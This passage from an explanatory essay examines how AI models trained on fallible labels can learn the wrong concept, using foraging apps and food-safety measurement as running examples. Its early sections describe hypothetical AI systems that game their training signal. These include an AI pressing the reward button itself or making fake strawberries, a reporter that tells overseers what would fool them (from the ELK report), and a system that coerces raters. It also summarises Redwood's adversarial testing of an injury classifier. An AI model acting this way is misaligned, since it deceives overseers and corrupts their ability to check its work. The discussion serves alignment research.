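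Each label comes at the end of a chain of causes. A farm grows a strawberry, and the first person carries it to the pedestal. The second person sees it, judges that it is a strawberry, and presses the button. The trainers want the AI to learn about the strawberry on the pedestal, but the training data contain only button presses. Several other concepts fit the same data, such as "things from strawberry farms", "things that make the second person think of a strawberry" and "whatever gets the button pressed".

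A realistic plastic strawberry fits two of those concepts. If nobody put one on the pedestal during training, no label rules it out. If the AI later makes one, the second person presses the button, which looks like confirmation. A small robot that runs over and presses the button itself would get the same result.

Mistakes in the labels make matters worse. Suppose the AI learns from 1,000 objects. Three of them are wax fruits good enough to fool the second person. Once she also slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. The concepts then predict the labels as follows:

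| Concept | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| There is a strawberry on the pedestal | 996 |
| The second person believes she sees a strawberry | 999 |
| Something presses the button | 1,000 |

Arbital's general explanation for this order is that a concept from late in the chain already reflects the earlier steps, because real strawberries cause the belief and the belief causes the button press. Errors that come later in the chain are missed by an earlier concept. If the AI understands the whole room well enough, the best predictor of the labels is therefore always "whatever gets the button pressed". An AI that understands fruit but not people would do best with the intended concept, so the problem might appear only as the AI becomes more capable.

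Running more experiments doesn't necessarily help. An AI unsure which concept was right could press the button with nothing on the pedestal, and the result would support the wrong one. The article suggests that the AI could ask in words, before making anything, whether people meant strawberries or things that look like strawberries to them. It could also stay close to the labelled examples, for instance by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket.

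Another suggestion is to stop the AI from using its knowledge of the second person when it forms the concept. But a description of the object alone can become so detailed that it amounts to a description of what fools her. The article describes this as a serious but not hopeless problem.

### Random slips and shared mistakes

The scarf and the wax fruits are different kinds of error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a form of measurement and split the error into parts. In simplified form, an annotator's label is

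Y = μ + β + ρ + σ,

where μ is the true value. The other terms are the difficulty of the item (β), the annotator's lasting tendencies (ρ), such as strictness or lack of expertise, and passing circumstances (σ), such as tiredness. For labels that are simply right or wrong, the sum determines the probability of a right answer.

They applied the model to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Error rates varied more between items than between annotators or rounds of labelling. On the model's scale, the standard deviations were 0.74 for items, 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for rounds. The odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for others, but that figure is partly circular because the researchers used the annotators' own labels to decide which items were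 ambiguous.

Adding annotators reduces the errors they make independently, but not the errors they share. Suppose each mushroom adviser independently mislabels 10% of porcini. A majority vote of three advisers is wrong on 2.8% of them, and a vote of nine on less than 0.1%. Now suppose 3% of the porcini have larvae under a perfect cap. Nearly every adviser calls those fit to eat, so the error rate stays at about 3% however many advisers vote.

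Checking for disagreement wouldn't reveal these errors either. In their main analysis, Chew and colleagues count a label as wrong when it departs from the annotators' consensus, so a mistake that everybody makes doesn't count as an error at all. By that standard, the wormy porcini would have some of the most reliable labels in the dataset. (They also ran an analysis that counts a label as wrong if the annotator later rejected it, but an adviser who never cuts the mushroom open has no reason to do that.)

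Shared mistakes are also easier for a model to learn, because they follow a pattern. A clean cap leads to the label "fit to eat", whatever is inside. Whether an error is random depends partly on what the model can observe. A slip of the finger follows no such pattern unless the model can see its cause. If the AI in the strawberry example can see the banana peel on the floor, it can predict even that error.

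### Two reporters with the same answers

A model can learn the wrong concept even when every label is correct. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) show why in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using an imaginary security system that protects a diamond. A model called the predictor receives the current camera view and a possible series of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video is rated best.

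Some plans look good on camera but are bad in reality. The system might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. People would rate these videos highly. But to predict them correctly, the model probably had to represent that the diamond would be gone. The difficulty is extracting that information, whereas in the porcini case, a model given only photographs of clean caps has no information about the larvae.

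Christiano and colleagues propose training a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" This resembles using a probe to read a bird's age from a species model, except that researchers can label birds as juvenile or adult, but nobody can label the cases where the camera fools everyone. The reporter has to learn from easier cases, where people are sure of the answer, and then generalise to the ones they can't label.

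Let z be the predictor's internal state and v(z) the video it predicts. At least two reporters would give the right answer in every easy case:

- The *direct translator* answers f(z), where f finds the diamond's location in the predictor's internal state and expresses it in human terms.
- The *human simulator* answers h(v(z)), where h is what a person would conclude from watching that video. (It also takes the planned actions into account.)

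If people judge every training case correctly, f(z) = h(v(z)) for all of them, so both reporters get the same score and the data don't favor either. They disagree only when the video would fool a person, which is when people need the reporter. If people misjudge some training cases, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

The report then looks for a training method that would always produce the direct translator. For each idea, it searches for a counterexample, a coherent situation where the method would produce a human simulator instead. One idea is to have a person operate the security system, try to fool other people and then label the results. The operator knows about tricks that an observer would miss, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get some labels wrong. But a reporter that simulates an extremely careful observer, who checks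 every trick a human could think of, would match all the labels and still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

Training could also favour the simpler reporter. The human simulator needs a model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a mapping between the predictor's concepts and human ones. That mapping is short if the two sets of concepts roughly match. But if the predictor represents the world atom by atom, the mapping for "diamond in the room" alone could be longer than a model of human reasoning. Favouring the faster reporter has a similar weakness, because a larger predictor can also make translation slower.

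In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report, offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One winning proposal imagines a thief raising a screen in front of the camera, faster each time, until the screen goes up between two frames. At that point, the human simulator abruptly changes its answer, although what happened in the room has barely changed. Training could penalise such jumps. But if the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" changes its internal state only slightly while reversing the meaning, so the direct translator's answer would jump too. The centre found counterexamples to all the main types of proposal, which covered about 90% of the entries.

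These counterexamples show that none of the methods in the report can guarantee a direct translator, but they don't show that training would usually produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if it fails in even one plausible situation, because they want one that would still work for systems much more capable than people. They also consider it plausible that ordinary training would find the direct translator, since the predictor has already done most of the computation needed to answer questions.

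### Whether the property exists outside the labeller's mind

*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This assumes that human concepts have counterparts in the AI's model, but in *The Pointers Problem*, alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that some may not.

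The argument starts from the observation that people mostly care about things they infer and can't directly observe. They want other people, including strangers they will never meet, to be happy and not just look happy. An AI that learns from their reactions can easily miss the difference. Suppose it shows someone pictures of several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person gives a lower rank to the worlds where news photographs show mass graves, but doesn't notice the killings in the others. The AI may conclude that people want killings kept out of the news.

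What people want depends on variables in their own picture of the world, and that picture may be wrong. This makes it hard to have an AI aim for what is actually the case instead of what the person believes. For example, somebody might want ghosts to be happy. If the AI uses that person's picture, it will make bad predictions, because there are no ghosts, but if it uses a more accurate one, "the happiness of ghosts" doesn't refer to anything. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's picture of it, and what it means for them to correspond.

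Species-level edibility is a mild case of this problem. A toxicologist's model of a milkcap would include compounds, doses and the effect of boiling, but it might not have a single variable that matches "edible", since Finns and North Americans classify the same species differently. Whether this plate of food will make this person ill is a much more definite property. Choosing the property carefully before collecting labels can therefore avoid part of the problem.

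Many human concepts do have a clear counterpart. Wentworth's example is trees. Trees recur across the Earth, and studying one helps in predicting others, so even an alien with a very different picture of the world could recognise the pattern. A capable AI would have reason to learn the concept even if nobody labelled a tree.

### Would a capable model learn the intended concept?

The tree example supports the optimistic view that a capable model will learn what people mean because their concepts are simple and useful for prediction. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between two people who disagree about this, gives several more reasons for optimism.

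One reason for optimism is the number of examples. Suppose an AI sees a trillion situations that somebody would call happy or unhappy, including thousands of odd cases. Each example rules out some wrong versions of the concept, and the versions that remain may differ only in ways that don't matter. For example, the AI might think that people simulated on a computer can be happy too, which an optimist would accept. But it would be a disaster if the AI counted people as happy when they act happy but feel nothing, so the examples would have to rule that version out.

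Another reason is the order in which a system learns. Early in training, it doesn't have a detailed model of who rates its behaviour or how. "Don't hurt people" is then a much easier lesson to learn from the ratings, and it might persist after the system learns more about the raters.

The sceptic in the dialogue accepts much of this, including that a capable AI will probably have something close to the human concept of happiness, even without labels. But having the concept doesn't mean the AI will act on it. Training rewards high ratings, so when the highest-rated action isn't the one that makes people happiest, a system that aims for ratings does better than one that aims for happiness. The optimist replies that trainers could punish the worst behaviour in a simulation, such as forcing the raters to press "thumbs up". The sceptic answers that this training wouldn't distinguish the two aims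 either. The real raters, outside the simulation, would give a bad rating to forcing the simulated ones, so a system that aimed only for real ratings would also behave well in the simulation.

The optimist also sees a problem with the optimistic view. The system has to generalise from "stabbing people is bad" and "shooting people is bad" to "injuring people is bad", or it will look for methods of injury that nobody mentioned. But it mustn't generalise further to "do whatever the raters would approve of", which also fits all the examples.

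A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Assume that training favours the shortest complete explanation of the labels, which consists of a concept plus a list of the labels it gets wrong. Let K be the extra information, in bits, needed to describe how the labeller judges things instead of describing the property alone. If N labels include m systematic mistakes, the intended concept has to list those mistakes, which takes about

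log₂(number of ways to choose m items from N)

bits. The labeller's way of judging predicts the mistakes, so it needs no list. Listing the three wax fruits among 1,000 labels takes about 27 bits. If K is 1,000 bits, the intended concept easily gives the shorter explanation.

Now suppose the trainers collect a million labels and 3,000 of them are mistakes, the same rate as before. Listing the mistakes takes over 29,000 bits, so modelling the labeller gives the shorter explanation. Here more data makes the model less likely to learn the right concept, though it usually helps, because it provides more evidence of how the labeller goes wrong. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues expect that if training an honest reporter takes 10,000 examples, it will tolerate error rates well below one in 10,000.

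Neural networks don't literally search for the shortest explanation, and nobody knows K for a real system. But K is probably lower for models that already have to predict people. A model trained on human writing has had to learn a lot about what people believe and what mistakes they make, so reusing that knowledge may be easy. Christiano and colleagues consider such reuse almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and the reporter together. The optimistic argument is therefore strongest for a model that has learned a lot about mushrooms but little about mushroom advisers, and current chatbots don't fit that description.

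### An injury classifier for fiction

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested in 2022 how well labels can define a concept when nothing is hidden from the labellers. As Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes, the team wanted a language model to continue stories without anybody getting hurt. They trained it on fan fiction, much of it about a teenage spy, and paid people to label whether possible continuations included an injury. They then trained a classifier on the labels, so that the system could generate many continuations and keep one that the classifier rated safe.

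Even this concept was hard to define. The labellers needed eight pages of instructions on unclear cases, under which injuries to vampires counted but injuries to skeletons and zombies didn't. The classifier also gave odd results. In one test, a plane had dropped a nuclear bomb, and the only continuation that scored below the 0.8% limit was an author's note to readers, which contained no injuries but didn't continue the story.

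Redwood then paid people to find continuations that clearly described an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. The team collected about 6,000 such examples and retrained the classifier on them. People could still find failures after the retraining, but it took them an average of 26 minutes, up from 13.

Many of the remaining failures were bizarre. In one, a man's eyes exploded in the middle of a gentle romantic scene, and the text then turned into something like an advertisement for patrol boats. In another, a man sat in his fireplace and let the flames touch his flesh. The classifier gave each text a 0.1% chance of containing an injury.

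The classifier missed the exploding eyes, which any labeller would have caught, so it hadn't learned to imitate the labellers, but it hadn't learned the concept of injury either. It seems to have relied partly on the genres and tones that usually accompany violence. This is the same kind of failure as identifying porcini by their wicker baskets. The result counts against the hope that a few thousand difficult examples will rule out every wrong concept, at least for a model of that size.

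Astral Codex Ten gives several possible explanations. Redwood retrained the classifier only four times, and more rounds with fewer examples each might have worked better. The instructions may also have been at fault, because they rewarded people for finding low scores. This encouraged borderline injuries, while Redwood mainly wanted flagrant ones. Other failures occurred because the classifier understood the stories poorly. In one story, a woman had to press a button before a timer ran out to stop a crate from crushing her legs. The continuation said only that the timer ran out, and the classifier didn't infer that the crate had crushed her legs. Current models would do much better on that story, so the experiment is weak evidence about them.

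### Learning from a weaker labeller

To find out whether a model copies its labeller's mistakes, researchers need labels that are sometimes wrong and a separate set of correct ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model in place of a fallible human labeller and trained a much larger model on its labels. They then compared the larger model with a copy trained on the correct labels instead.

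Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

(accuracy with weak labels − weak labeller's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak labeller's accuracy).

If the labeller is right 60% of the time, and the larger model reaches 75% accuracy when trained on the labeller's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the larger model has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. A model that only imitated the labeller would recover none of it.

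When a GPT-2-level model labelled language tasks for GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80% when the training let it keep confident answers that disagreed with the labels. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task that is closer to the alignment problem because it concerns human judgments that are hard to check.

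The results partly support the optimistic view, because the larger model often gave the right answer where its labeller had been wrong. It had probably met similar tasks in its earlier training, so the labels may mainly have shown it which of its existing abilities to use. But Burns and colleagues point out that GPT-2's mistakes may have been harder for GPT-4 to imitate than human mistakes would be. GPT-4 had little reason to have learned how GPT-2 goes wrong, so K in the earlier calculation may have been high. Human mistakes are much easier for a language model to learn, since the text it trains on is full of them.

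## Ways to measure and reduce the gap

A developer can check whether a model predicts something it clearly shouldn't, even when nobody has recorded the needed property. For example, a spoilage score for porcini might respond to the kitchen table that appears in most photographs of rotten ones. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test for such failures of *discriminant validity*, the part of construct validity that requires a measure not to capture some other property.

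### Testing for the wrong target

The test requires an acceptable stand-in for the property the user needs to know about, and a record of the thing the model shouldn't predict. For the porcini, these could be a laboratory result showing whether bacteria levels are high or low, and a note of whether the photograph shows a kitchen table. The null hypothesis is that the score predicts the table at least as well as it predicts the bacteria.

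Coston first converts the score into a probability for each outcome, fitting each conversion separately on data held back for the purpose. The loss L measures how far a probability was from what actually happened. For photograph i, the difference is

Δᵢ = Lᵢ(table) − Lᵢ(bacteria),

which is positive if the score did better on bacteria. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and then computes

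W = sign(Δ₁)·rank(|Δ₁|) + … + sign(Δₙ)·rank(|Δₙ|).

If W is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the developer can reject the null hypothesis. With several stand-ins, the developer instead ranks the losses within each case, with 1 for the best-predicted outcome, and averages the unwanted outcome's rank across cases.

Coston tried this test on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and earlier grades. The stand-ins for success were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. The test ranked these three outcomes and an unwanted one, either gender or race, by how well the model predicted them. If the model predicted all four equally well, the unwanted outcome would have an average rank of 2.5. Gender ranked last for 45.7% of students and first for only 2.4%, so the model passed for gender. It failed for race, which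 ranked first for 91% of students. A second version, trained to hide race, also failed.

The result for race is weaker than it looks, because 93% of the students in the data were white. If the score were pure noise, the conversion would give every student a 93% probability of being white and a 50% probability of above-median first-year grades. With logarithmic loss, each white student would have a loss of −ln 0.93 ≈ 0.07 for race, and every student would have a loss of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 for grades. A useless score would therefore seem to predict race better than grades for 93% of the students. Coston intends the conversion to remove the effect of such base rates, but this example suggests it can have the opposite effect.

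There is still good reason to worry about the original model. It ranks a random white student above a random non-white one 89% of the time, but it ranks a student with good first-year grades above one without them only 63% of the time. These figures don't depend on how common each outcome is. The case against the second version is much weaker, since its predictions correlated less with race than with any of the three measures of success. A developer could make the losses comparable by choosing outcomes that are about equally common, or by measuring how much each loss improves on that of a constant guess.

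Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, using re-arrest to stand in for reoffending. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025, which was corrected for running two tests. Coston treats such a result as inconclusive because a larger sample might reverse it. A pass would also have proved little, since a score can predict re-arrest better than race even if re-arrest is a poor record of crime.

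How much a developer can learn by checking a classifier against a stand-in also depends on whether the stand-in is a cause or a consequence of the needed property. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) analyze this for calibration across groups in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*. Suppose a developer uses gas, a consequence of spoilage, to check whether a spoilage score is equally calibrated for porcini and chanterelles. If equally spoiled mushrooms of both species give off the same gas, then a score that is unequally calibrated against gas must also be unequally calibrated against spoilage. Equal calibration against gas does not prove equal calibration against spoilage, because a noisy sensor could hide a difference.

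Hours in a warm bag cause spoilage, while gas results from it, so the two proxies require different reasoning. If both species spoil at the same rate, equal calibration against hours guarantees equal calibration against spoilage. But if one species gives off less gas when equally spoiled, a score that looks fair when judged by gas will usually be unfair when judged by spoilage, much as the hospital algorithm looked fair when judged by cost.

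### Varying the assumed error in the labels

A developer can also assume that some labels are wrong and calculate how much those errors would change the results. Suppose mushroom advisers judge 1,000 porcini from the outside and call 100 of them unfit. A model flags 80 of those, so it appears to miss 20%. But the advisers also passed 30 porcini that had larvae under a perfect cap. If the model flagged all 30, its true miss rate is 20 out of 130, or 15%. If it flagged none of them, the rate is 50 out of 130, or 38%.

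Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derive the general formula. Let c be the share of all cases that the labels mark as problems and the model catches, m the share that the labels mark and the model misses, and α the share that are problems although the labels don't mark them. Then

m / (m + c + α) ≤ true miss rate ≤ (m + α) / (m + c + α).

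Fogliato and colleagues applied this method to COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. A common reply was that these differences follow from different rates of re-arrest. Fogliato and colleagues therefore supposed that the true rates of reoffending were equal, which would mean that a further 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught. The differences in error rates then grew for most ways of dividing those defendants between high and low scores. In their main calculation, they assume that no arrest was mistaken and that the records were complete for Black defendants, though they show how to relax the second assumption.

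Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automate this kind of analysis. Their program searches all the causal explanations that fit the data and a chosen amount of label error, and reports the best and worst values that a fairness measure could have. They tried it on 14 standard datasets. On one, they had trained a model to have equal error rates across groups. When they allowed 5% of the labels to be wrong and 5% of the population to be missing, even the largest possible difference between the groups was consistent with the data.

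That is a worst case. Extra assumptions would narrow the range, but they can be wrong. For example, if we assume that the advisers' oversights had nothing to do with how a mushroom looks, the model would flag 80% of the 30 wormy porcini they missed, and its miss rate would stay at exactly 20%. But the advisers missed those porcini because they looked perfect, so a model that judges photographs would probably miss them too. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with few assumptions and adding others one at a time to see which of them produce the reassuring result.

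A developer has to cut some mushrooms open to find out how many wormy ones the advisers missed, because the number can't be calculated. If the developer cut a random 200 of the 900 porcini that the advisers had passed and found larvae in seven, the true share of wormy mushrooms among the 900 would probably lie between 1% and 7%. The sample would also show how many of those seven the model had flagged.

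### Sensors for spoilage

Decaying food gives off gases, many of which appear before any visible change, according to *Smart Chemical Sensors for Monitoring and Detection of Spoilage*. An electronic nose combines several gas sensors with software that has learned to recognise their joint pattern, so it could detect decay in a mushroom that still looks firm and white. Of the egg-testing methods reviewed in *Smart Egg Processing in the Digital Food Era, Part I*, electronic noses come closest to measuring the chemistry of spoilage. One of them classified eggs by storage time and was correct for up to 92.86% of the eggs in a separate test set. But an egg kept cold for three weeks may be in better condition than one left in the sun for three days.

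For fish, laboratories often measure total volatile basic nitrogen, a group of compounds that includes ammonia. *Intelligent Gas Sensors for Food Safety and Quality Monitoring* reports that this works better for advanced spoilage than for early spoilage, so a low reading is only modest reassurance. Another review, *Advancing Analytical Technologies for Rapid Food Freshness Detection*, warns that freshness indicators are not in themselves food-safety hazards. Enoki fresh from the packet could carry *Listeria* and still pass all of these tests. "Fresh" is therefore still a proxy for "safe", though a much closer one than the species name.

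Storage time and temperature can help estimate whether food is still fresh. *A Patch-Aligned Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Non-Destructive Freshness Monitoring* gives the storage life of cultivated button mushrooms as one to three days at 20–25 °C and five to seven days at 0–2 °C. *Application of Image Computing in Non-Destructive Detection of Chinese Cuisine* describes a series of smart refrigerators that uses image recognition to identify more than 500 foods, tracks how long each has been stored and gives spoilage alerts. Identifying the food is useful here because foods keep for different lengths of time. However, the refrigerator has no record of conditions before the food was put inside, such as an afternoon in a warm car.

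Good laboratory results may not carry over to a kitchen or packing shed. Spectrometers measure how food absorbs or reflects light of different wavelengths. They need calibration for each product and can lose accuracy when the instrument or surroundings change, according to *Multimodal AI for Real‐Time Food Safety and Quality*.

Ordinary cameras have similar problems. *Phenotypic Analysis of Edible Mushroom Fruiting Bodies in Monocular RGB Images* covers 76 studies, only five of which were mainly about use in production. One mushroom detector in the review scored 98.49% on a lenient measure, which accepts a box that only roughly matches the mushroom's position, but 39.73% on small mushrooms. A round cap also looks oval from the side, so the same mushroom's shape can be assessed differently depending on the camera angle.

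### Finding insects without cutting

*Postharvest Fruit Grading Technologies and Equipment* reports that X-rays can reveal cavities and insects that are invisible from outside. In one study it covers, models detected internal browning in apples with 96% accuracy and did as well with single flat images as with three-dimensional scans. Flat images are cheaper, but X-ray equipment still costs too much and needs too many safety precautions for a forager's kitchen.

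The choice of test specimens can make such methods look better than they are. For *Non-Destructive Detection of Elasmopalpus lignosellus Infestation in Fresh Asparagus*, a specialist sliced each asparagus spear lengthwise to check for larval damage, which is far better than judging from the outside. But only spears with clear internal damage stayed in the infested class, so the test probably included few early infestations, which are harder to detect. The same problem arises with stored wheat. Rice weevils lay their eggs inside the kernels, and *Detection of Hidden Pest Rice Weevil (Sitophilus oryzae) in Wheat Kernels* describes the standard methods for finding them as slow, insensitive or demanding to operate.

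A sensor that counted insects perfectly would still need a different setting for each food. *Acoustic Detection of Insects in Stored Products* explains that an international standard for cereals sets the limit at one insect per kilogram. That is far stricter than the American level for canned mushrooms.

Border inspectors check citrus for fruit flies by cutting open at least 300 fruits from a consignment, according to *Application of an Electronic Nose for Early Detection of Tephritidae Infestation*. If 1% of the fruit is infested, the chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If only one fruit in 1,000 is infested, the chance rises to 74%, so inspectors will usually pass the consignment.

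Telling cooks to cut mushrooms lengthwise may do more good than a better camera for finding larvae. Cooks slice porcini anyway, so they can check every one without wasting any. A sensor would be valuable to a fruit importer, who can't sell the fruit that inspectors have cut.

### Tests for toxins

A chemical test can detect a poison without anyone identifying the mushroom. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Graphitized Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes Combined with Orbitrap High-Resolution Mass Spectrometry*, tested 45 wild mushroom samples for ten toxins. The samples came from parts of Guizhou, in southwestern China, where mushroom poisoning is common. Ten samples (22%) contained at least one of the toxins.

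Some of the samples contained amatoxins although they didn't look like *Amanita*, the genus of the death cap. One reading for α-amanitin, a major amatoxin, was 114 milligrams per kilogram, compared with 281 in samples that did look like death caps. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that identification by appearance is risky. A correct species name might still have revealed the danger, since mushrooms in other genera, such as the funeral bell, also contain amatoxins. But the assay would have detected the toxins even if an app had misidentified the mushrooms.

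The 22% figure measures how often a toxin was present, not how often a meal would have been dangerous. One sample that resembled *Termitomyces* contained 0.82 milligrams of muscarine per kilogram, so a 200-gram portion would hold about 0.16 milligrams. Whether that would make anyone ill depends on the dose and the person. The method also requires a mass spectrometer and detects only ten toxins. The poison in morels, which chemists haven't identified, isn't among them.

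A portable test exists for the deadliest group. *Lateral flow immunoassay (LFIA) for the detection of lethal amatoxins from mushrooms* (Bever, Adams and colleagues, 2020) describes a test strip that detects 10 billionths of a gram of α- or γ-amanitin per millilitre. Extraction and testing together take about ten minutes. *Amanitins*, a review, reports that an older colour test had many problems and that use of the newer strip tests is spreading because they are quick, simple and fairly cheap.

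Amatoxins cause most mushroom deaths, so a test strip that detects them could prevent more serious harm than any freshness sensor. But a negative result applies only to the mushroom tested. If a basket of 30 mushrooms contains one death cap, a forager who tests three at random has a one-in-ten chance of testing it.

Doctors can also test a patient's urine for amatoxins. This is closer to the harm itself, because it shows that the poison has entered the body. The test can guide treatment, but it becomes reliable only about six hours after the meal, which is too late to help someone decide what to eat. Keller and colleagues also note that the amatoxin level doesn't indicate how severe the poisoning is.

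The table compares what a reassuring result from each method leaves open.

| Method | What it detects | Hazards that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic nose | Gases from decay | Harmful bacteria on fresh food, many toxins |
| Time and temperature record | Conditions in which bacteria grow | Earlier contamination, larvae, toxins |
| X-ray | Tunnels and cavities | Bacteria, toxins, very young larvae |
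| Cutting lengthwise | Larvae, tunnels, discoloured flesh | Bacteria, toxins |
| Amatoxin strip | Amatoxins in the mushroom tested | Other toxins, spoilage, untested mushrooms |

### Labels for condition as well as name

When a photograph shows something about an organism's condition, developers can add labels for it to their existing data. On iNaturalist, volunteers can mark an insect as an egg, larva, pupa or adult, and a plant as flowering or fruiting. These annotations help naturalists study seasons and life cycles, and a model could learn to predict them alongside the species. But a closed, poisonous ackee and an open, ripe one are both "fruiting", so an app for cooks would need a further label for ripeness.

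Volunteers choose which photographs to annotate, which can distort a model's probabilities. Suppose 100 of 1,000 porcini photographs show decayed specimens. Because decay is striking, volunteers mark the condition of 60 of the decayed specimens but only 90 of the 900 fresh ones. Decay then appears in 60 of the 150 annotated photographs, or 40%, while the true share is 10%. A model trained on the annotated photographs would greatly overestimate the chance that an average mushroom is decayed.

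If the chance of annotation depends only on whether the mushroom is decayed, a developer can correct for the uneven annotation. Volunteers annotated 60% of the decayed specimens and 10% of the fresh ones, so the odds of decay in the annotated set are six times too high. Dividing the annotated ratio of decayed to fresh specimens, 60:90, by six gives the true ratio, 10:90. But the developer needs to know both annotation rates, and someone would have to label a random sample to estimate them. The correction also fails if volunteers mainly annotate the worst cases, because the annotated set then contains few mushrooms that have only begun to rot.

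The source of the labels matters more than their number. A developer could photograph each mushroom whole, then cut it open and record what is inside, instead of collecting advisers' verdicts on the outside. The developer could also photograph the same mushrooms every few hours at a known temperature and measure the bacteria each time. A model trained on these labels can learn faint outward signs that advisers never noticed. If there are no such signs, the developer will find out that the app needs another source of information.

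### Asking a question or declining to answer

The forager often has the missing information or can get it in a few seconds. An app can ask when the mushrooms were picked, what they look like when cut, how the cook will prepare them and who will eat them. Developers can calculate in advance how useful a question would be. Suppose 5% of correctly identified porcini are unsafe, and cutting them open reveals brown flesh or tunnels in half of the unsafe ones and a tenth of the safe ones. Among those that look clean inside, the share that is unsafe falls from 5% to 2.8%.

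Suppose a bad meal is 30 times as bad for a forager as a good meal is good. This forager should not eat the mushrooms when the risk of a bad meal is 5%, but should when it is 2.8%. Of every 1,000 porcini meals, 855 safe ones and 25 unsafe ones look clean when cut, so asking the forager to cut the mushrooms gains the equivalent of 855 − 30 × 25 = 105 good meals. If a bad meal is 100 times as bad, the forager should refuse the mushrooms however they look when cut, so asking gains nothing. An app should therefore ask who will eat the mushrooms before it asks anyone to cut them.

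The app should first ask questions that could reveal a deadly species, such as whether there is a sac around the base of the stem, and only then ask about cooking, because cooking doesn't make a death cap safe. Users can also give wrong or incomplete answers. Someone who says "I picked them this morning" may not think to mention that the mushrooms sat in a warm car.

Chatbots are well suited to asking follow-up questions, but counting correct identifications doesn't measure whether they ask the right ones. A more direct test would pair two cases with the same photograph of porcini. In one, the simulated user has kept the mushrooms in a cool basket for two hours, and in the other they have been in a plastic bag in a hot car all day. The user reveals how the mushrooms were stored only when asked. A chatbot that never asks will have to give both users the same advice, which will be wrong for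 one of them.

An app can also decline to answer. FungiCLEF sets a penalty of 100 for calling a poisonous species edible and 1 for calling an edible species poisonous. If the penalty for declining is 0.2 on that scale, the app should say "edible" when the probability that the species is poisonous is below 0.2%, say "poisonous" when it is above 80%, and decline in between.

Like the contest's penalties, this rule helps only when the species is uncertain. To decline when a porcini might be rotten, the app must estimate the chance that the meal is unsafe, including uncertainty about the mushroom's condition and cooking. Developers should also report how often the app declines, because an app could avoid all dangerous answers by always declining, which would make it useless.

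### Telling the user what the answer covers

The easiest fix is to state what the label means. Instead of "edible", a mushroom app could display: "Probably porcini. Safe for most people if fresh and well cooked. This photo can't show age or larvae, so cut the mushroom lengthwise to check." Unlike a general notice not to rely on the app, this message tells the user how to check for hazards that the photo doesn't show.

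It is uncertain whether people would do this, and other predictive tools have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues describe an early-warning system that tells schools in Wisconsin which pupils are likely to drop out. An observational study suggested that it had little or no effect on the pupils' success. In a large randomised pilot, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended the most suitable employment programme for each jobseeker. A six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that data-driven advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. In the Georgia State trial, advisers worked with the students, whereas someone who reads a warning on a screen has to act on it without help. All three cases concern institutions, so they are only a rough guide to how a hungry forager would react.

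A developer could compare different screens by showing each to a randomly chosen group of users. If 40% of users cut their mushrooms open after seeing "edible", about 390 people in each group would be enough to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 50%. Detecting a fall in illness from 5% to 4% would take about 6,700 people in each group. Most developers would therefore measure cutting, which is itself a proxy for avoiding illness. Cutting is a reasonable proxy only if users who find larvae then throw the mushrooms away.

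### Inspecting the whole harvest

Swiss mushroom inspectors offer a way to reduce the gap that doesn't depend on photographs. In 2014, inspectors in the French-speaking part of the country checked 4,504 harvests. According to figures cited by Keller and colleagues, 37.9% contained inedible species, 12.5% (about 563 harvests) contained poisonous ones and 1.7% (about 77) contained lethal ones.

These figures aren't directly comparable with an app's error rate, because they count harvests, not single mushrooms. They also don't measure how often inspectors overlooked something or how many poisonings they prevented. The checks are voluntary, so the foragers who came may have been less sure of their finds than those who stayed away, and some would have thrown out the doubtful mushrooms anyway.

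Even so, they point to a weakness that better image recognition wouldn't fix. A forager with an app chooses which mushrooms to photograph, and may skip a death cap that looks just like the others. If the forager photographs five mushrooms out of 30 at random, the photos will leave out a single death cap five times out of six. An inspector sees all 30, and can also smell the mushrooms, cut them, and ask where they grew and how long they have been in the bag. An inspection therefore combines several of the other repairs in one visit.

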